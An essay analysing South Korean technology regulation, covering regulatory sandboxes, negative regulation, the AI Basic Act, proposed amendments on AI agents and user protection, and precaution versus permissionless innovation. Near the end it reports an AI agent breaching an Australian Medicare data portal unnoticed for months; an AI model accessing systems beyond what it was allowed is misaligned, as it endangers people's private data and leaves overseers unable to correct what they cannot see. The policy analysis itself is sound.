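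Despite these complaints, more than 90% of participating firms were satisfied in a government survey in the scheme's second year, as Moon reports in *Government: "Over 90% of Participants Satisfied with Regulatory Sandbox"*. They still worried that they would have to stop while the law was pending. The survey covered only companies that had been admitted, which had good reason to prefer temporary permission to none.

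The government has acknowledged some of the faults, and in 2025 it issued standard operating guidelines for all ministries. 권 (2026), a patent attorney writing in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, explains that officials had repeatedly imposed excessive conditions, used unclear measures of success and been slow to revise the law. Guidelines can make conditions more consistent, but they don't oblige the National Assembly to pass a bill. Yun notes that the law still does not require legislators or ministries to finish revising a rule before an exemption runs out.

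### People who never applied

권 also raises the issue of people who are included in a trial without having agreed to it. On 6 May 2026 the science ministry granted an exemption for an AI system that helps treat severely injured patients. The system records video in a trauma room, where many patients are unconscious. The hospital may record them without prior consent if it seeks their consent afterwards and removes identifying details. The same day, the ministry allowed delivery robot operators to use unedited street footage to make the robots safer. A third exemption, in July, covered a service that compares callers' voices with those of known phone fraudsters.

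All three projects have an obvious public benefit. But the patients, pedestrians and callers they affect did not apply to take part in a sandbox, and a warning to customers doesn't reach them. A patient who refuses consent afterwards can't undo the recording, and a wrongly flagged caller may never find out why the call ended.

권 would let such trials continue but require firms to test their safeguards as seriously as their technology, including limits on access, how long they keep the data, and when they will halt the trial. An exemption lifts only the rules it names, so other duties and liability for damage remain. These protections help someone who can show a loss more than a pedestrian who doesn't know that a robot's owner has kept the footage.

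Negative regulation would not solve this problem, because a firm that needs no permission does not have to explain its safeguards to anyone in advance. An official reviewing an application for permission can at least ask about bystanders.

### From exemption to general rule

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that makes a sandbox practice part of the general law. Firms that needed original recordings for certain services, such as detecting telephone fraud or improving delivery robots, had been able to use them only inside a sandbox. The amendment lets developers use personal data to build AI when data stripped of identifying details would not be enough. Developers must show a public or social need, take stronger security measures and use only data they collected lawfully. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation,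 in late February 2027 at the earliest.

The amendment addresses the complaint that trials lead to no lasting change, and it opens the practice to firms that never entered a sandbox. However, the Personal Information Protection Commission must still approve each use, so the amendment replaces a temporary exemption with a permanent approval procedure. This is not negative regulation, because a firm still may not use the data without permission. For personal data that may well be the right choice, given how little the people in the recordings can do to protect themselves.

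### President Lee's call for negative regulation

In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung called for Korea to move from positive to negative regulation. ITIF welcomed this as a bold step and urged ministries to apply the principle in their daily work. On 3 February 2026 Lee ordered a "zero-base" review of the rules for start-ups, according to the trade publication KoreaTechDesk. Start-up associations were somewhat sceptical. They wanted amended laws, and a continuing right to operate for firms that had proved themselves in a sandbox.

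Lee's government then reorganised the Regulatory Reform Committee as the Regulatory Rationalisation Committee, chaired by the President instead of the Prime Minister. This could help with disputes between ministries, which a sandbox official has little power to settle. But the committee's vice-chairman, Park Yong-jin, told the broadcaster KNN in July that setting standards for new industries mattered more than abolishing rules.

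In August, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised to make revising laws a compulsory part of the sandbox system and to open a single support centre for applicants. Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, told Yun that a single centre would achieve little unless somebody had the authority to resolve disagreements. He thinks only a general switch to negative lists will solve the problem.

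Chey Tae-won, who heads the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, proposed something more limited. He complained of an industrial estate where firms may make rice cakes but not bread, and suggested relaxing rules in two or three places or industries and measuring the benefits and side effects, as 황 (2026) reports in *최태원 "떡은 되고 빵은 안 된다"…AI로 규제부터 뜯어고치자*. If the relaxation covered every firm in a test site, competitors would not each need their own exemption. Test sites could also be compared with places that kept the old rules, a comparison the sandbox totals don't provide.

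The government's main proposal is a bill for special economic zones covering several provinces. 김 (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, describes a menu of about 320 exemptions from which local governments and firms could choose. They could also ask the state to suspend rules not on the menu. Officials said that most of the exemptions were new but admitted that they had not counted the overlaps with existing zones. The menu is still a list of permissions, and although the power to suspend other rules is more flexible, firms would still have to request a suspension.

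At the committee's meeting on 23 October 2026, Lee spoke of "rationalising" regulation rather than simply relaxing it. He wanted to keep making and strengthening rules that protect life, safety and property while quickly removing those that obstruct new industries, as 문장원 (2026) reports in *李 "규제 개선 중요하지만, 투자·창업·일자리 만들어냈는지도 중요"*. This is compatible with negative regulation, which can include strict prohibitions, but it doesn't require changing the default. Most of the measures that need new statutes still had no draft. For driverless ride services, the government intends to consult the taxi industry, including about taking a stake, before holding a trial in Gwangju in 2028.

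## Does the argument hold for AI?

It is unconfirmed whether Koo has commented publicly on AI law. One can still apply his reasoning to AI, but the conclusions are not his, and he might reject some of them.

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, is the obvious law to test Koo's reasoning on. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, after merging about 20 bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

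### How the Act regulates AI

The AI Basic Act has the default that advocates of negative regulation want. It is not a positive list, because it doesn't generally require a licence for AI products. It also doesn't prohibit any use of AI, and most systems fall outside its stricter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

But the Act does regulate in advance. Firms must tell users beforehand that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces. Realistic AI-generated sound, images and video need a more obvious notice.

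High-impact AI means systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring. Before launch, a firm must check whether its product belongs in this category, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, the firm must manage the risks, be able to explain the product's results, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Firms are encouraged but not required to assess the product's effects on basic rights, though public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed.

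Operators of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, have further duties. The law firm Cooley explains that they may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry.

A ride service was illegal if it was missing from the transport Act's list of exceptions. High-impact AI is also defined by a list, but an AI product missing from that list only escapes the extra duties. A product that legislators fail to foresee therefore reaches the market with too little supervision, so Koo's main complaint about lists doesn't apply here.

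The argument may still apply to the laws of particular industries. The lawyer 이 (2026) argues in *AX자율규제, 장식품이 아니라 주력 규제가 돼야* that positive-list regulation keeps out AI businesses that have no explicit basis in law. The legal AI, self-driving and drone industries all reported regulatory obstacles at a National Assembly forum described in Asia Business Daily's *Bipartisan Forum on AI Regulation Supplementation*. But a participant also called for a clear legal basis for legal technology, to prevent more disputes like the one over Lawtalk. A firm with powerful opponents may prefer a law that explicitly permits its business to one that doesn't mention it.

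The Act's penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required domestic representative or disobeying an order from the ministry. A firm that neglects the safeguards for high-impact AI would normally receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored the order. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines should not begin before late January 2027. A large company may worry more about the ministry's power to suspend a dangerous service.

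The Act imposes fairly light duties, in line with Koo's 2017 column, but it lacks the ruinous damages he relied on to keep companies careful.

### Too blunt or too weak?

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praises the Act's support for industry but calls its regulatory duties blunt. It makes four main objections:

- The definition of an AI system is so broad that it could include statistical models in spreadsheets.
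- Labels are technically fragile and don't address harms such as disinformation.
- The computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk.
- The duties for high-impact AI produce paperwork when the law should demand measurable results.

The first objection is weak, because the Act imposes no duties for an ordinary spreadsheet unless it falls into one of the regulated categories. The objection about labels is stronger, because a fraudster will not label a fake video and the people who do comply are mostly harmless. 윤주호, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, complains in *AI를 둘러싼 규제를 생각해 본다* (2026) that people blamed deepfakes when the technology was not at fault.

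ITIF is probably also right that computing power is a poor predictor of danger, but a regulator can know how much a model used before it is released. ITIF would replace the threshold with government tests of models already in use, which would provide better evidence, but only after the public had been exposed to the risk. Its proposal for measurable results could also be a form of regulation in advance, for example if a health ministry required diagnostic software to reach a certain accuracy before sale.

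Companies worried most about the vague boundary of the high-impact AI category. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a paper for the free-market institute 자유기업원, 전수봉 (2025) writes that companies welcomed a clearer legal framework but feared officials would apply the category broadly.

The government's draft decree, however, added nothing to the ten sectors in the statute and generally left out surveillance that poses no direct threat to life or physical safety, Lee (2025) reports in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. Robotic patrol dogs at a Hyundai Steel plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers, would probably not be subject to the extra duties.

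Civil society groups therefore think the law is too weak. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright, such as emotion recognition at work. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the small penalties, the exemption for defence and national security, and the inadequate remedies for people whom AI systems harm.

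The last problem arises partly from how the Act defines an AI business. A company that offers an AI product to others has duties, but a hospital, employer or bank that uses the product in its own decisions counts only as a user. Lee writes that such users don't even have to explain how they use AI.

Chang and colleagues note, though, that the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision, or demand an explanation, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. An employer could probably avoid this rule by having a manager approve the software's ranking. Legal scholars at a September 2026 conference wanted both explanations and a right to object for government decisions, according to 박종진 (2026), in *"공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야"*.

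Europe's law is stricter than Korea's on paper, but its rules do not always take effect first. The lawyer 이광욱 (2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems in hiring and credit scoring until December 2027. Korea's duties already apply, although its fines do not yet.

### Proposals to change the law

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Most would add duties or protections. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often in other organisations' computer systems. It would require firms to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside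 systems. Other bills cover security reviews in public bodies, software that assigns work to employees, and the protection of children.

Three bills would help firms. They would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling, divide the labelling duties between developers and service providers, and confirm that firms may train AI on non-personal data. It is unconfirmed whether any of the nine bills has passed.

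These are a small part of the total. Members had introduced 477 AI bills by November, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, according to 조벼리 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*. The presidential committee on AI strategy has adopted a framework to keep new laws consistent with the AI Basic Act.

Korea's media and communications regulator is preparing the most ambitious proposal, a separate law to protect users of AI services. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서효빈, 2026) reports that Kwon Eun-jeong, the law professor leading the work, presented an outline on 30 November 2026. The law would forbid firms to exploit users' vulnerabilities, obstruct cancellation or distort AI results for their own or a third party's benefit. Companion chatbots would need safeguards against emotional dependence and a way to respond to suicidal users, and younger users would have protective settings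 by default. AI agents would have to ask before important actions, keep records and stop immediately on request. If an agent acted without the user's confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume that the firm was negligent.

This is closer in form to Koo's 2017 proposal than the AI Basic Act is. The statute would set out users' rights and firms' minimum duties, and industry codes would set the technical methods. But the state would approve the codes and could impose fines linked to revenue, whereas Koo wanted companies or the market to choose the methods.

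Kim Ha-na, a lawyer who spoke at the same event, wanted companies to keep chat records and give users access to them. She also proposed allowing class actions and making companies prove they were not at fault. These measures would help damages work as Koo intended.

Companies worry about overlapping laws. A lawyer for Wrtn, a Korean AI company, wanted industry to try its own rules first and parliament to legislate where those rules fell short. In Asia Business Daily's *Jang Junyoung*, Jang Jun-young of the law firm Sejong also favours self-regulation based on trust. An internet industry association warned that a firm that builds a service on somebody else's model may become liable for features it cannot change.

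### Foresight and Collingridge's dilemma

The AI Basic Act gives some support to the claim that lawmakers can't foresee technology, since legislators were proposing special rules for agents within six months of its taking effect. This is a good reason to write flexible rules and revise them often, but not to wait for harm before regulating. Lawmakers who can't predict a product may not recognise the damage it does until the product is hard to change.

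David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it cheaply but doesn't yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Koo's argument draws on the first half of the dilemma, while supporters of early regulation draw on the second. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양승엽 (2025) writes that law usually follows technology, but that states are legislating early on AI partly because its side effects may be unprecedented.

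Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that could mean requiring firms to keep records, report accidents and be able to shut a system down. These duties apply in advance, but legislators can write them without knowing what will go wrong. They also make later regulation easier, so a supporter of Koo's approach has good reason to accept them.

### Can the law correct the harm afterwards?

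Regulation after the fact works best when somebody notices the harm, the victim can show who caused it, money can make up for it, and the people responsible can stop or reverse it. AI products differ a good deal in how well they meet these four conditions.

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and a hiring tool biased against the second group passes 300 from the first and 240 from the second. If the groups are equally qualified, the tool has wrongly denied the second group about 60 places. But none of the 760 people rejected from that group can tell whether they would have got one of those places.

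Someone with all the results could see the problem, because chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 400 times. A small employer with 50 applicants from each group would see 15 and 12 pass, which could easily be luck. The company selling the tool is much better placed to check, since it can combine results from many employers.

Money could compensate most of the victims, and the company could correct the tool. The main obstacle is that nobody notices the harm. Large damages awards won't solve this unless someone is required to keep the results and test them. The AI Basic Act's record-keeping duty helps, but it applies to the seller, and the employer that makes the decision has no duty to explain it.

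A companion chatbot used by a minor is a harder case for Koo's approach. Conversations are private, so parents may discover an unhealthy attachment very late. If a teenager dies, damages can't reverse the loss, and to win them the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death and that the company was negligent. Kim says this is difficult under current Korean law.

This is a strong case for requiring crisis responses and safer default settings before launch. Trying self-regulation first, as Wrtn suggests, would give legislators better evidence, but minors would bear most of the risk in the meantime. Age checks are more debatable because they may require adults to hand over personal data and could push teenagers towards foreign services with fewer safeguards. A duty to respond properly when a user talks about suicide has neither drawback.

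In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In some ways this case suits regulating after the fact. The company behind the agent is known and rich, and the direct damage was small. But the delay of about three months is worrying, because a public body can't close a gap or warn anyone about a breach it doesn't know about. If the agent had copied medical records, no payment could have made them private again. A less cooperative developer, or an anonymous person running a freely available model, might have been much harder to identify.

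A ban on hacking would not be enough either, because criminal law mainly concerns intent, and in such a case perhaps nobody intended a break-in. Shin Hye-jin, a Korean prosecutor, argued at the November event that the law should specify how careful developers have to be and which technical records they must keep. She expected the ministries to take years to agree.

The Korean proposals would cover such a breach unevenly. The amendment on agents directly addresses connections to outside systems. The user-protection law mainly covers the person who gives an agent a task, but the patients whose data is in a portal may not be users of the agent. A duty to report breaches promptly to the affected organisation would help these patients more.

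### Permissionless innovation and precaution

*Permissionless Innovation* (2014), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the best-known general defence of Koo's side. Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems later, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, education and changing social norms. He would restrict technologies in advance only in extreme cases, such as when harm is very likely, immediate and irreversible.

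The opposing view is the precautionary principle. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage because they lack full scientific certainty. Stronger versions require the innovator to prove that a product is safe.

Thierer's best reply is that delay can also do irreversible harm, to victims who are even harder to see. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 200 lives a year if it works, but might have a hidden flaw that would kill 3,000 people before anyone noticed. A two-year review would find any such flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the review leads to an expected 360 deaths through delay and prevents 300, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is 20%, it leads to 320 deaths and prevents 600.

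Supporters of precaution can reply that nobody knows which of these figures is right for a new kind of product. Learning by trial and error also depends on people noticing the errors and surviving them. Many precautions don't require a two-year wait. An agent can keep records from its first day, and a chatbot company can prepare for suicidal users while it builds the product.

The two sides may largely agree about the chatbot, since the worst outcome is irreversible and the basic safeguards are fairly cheap. They would probably disagree more about the hiring tool, whose harm is serious but not catastrophic. Thierer's approach would leave most of that problem to anti-discrimination law, but rejected applicants need evidence to use that law, and the evidence is in the records of the company they would have to sue.
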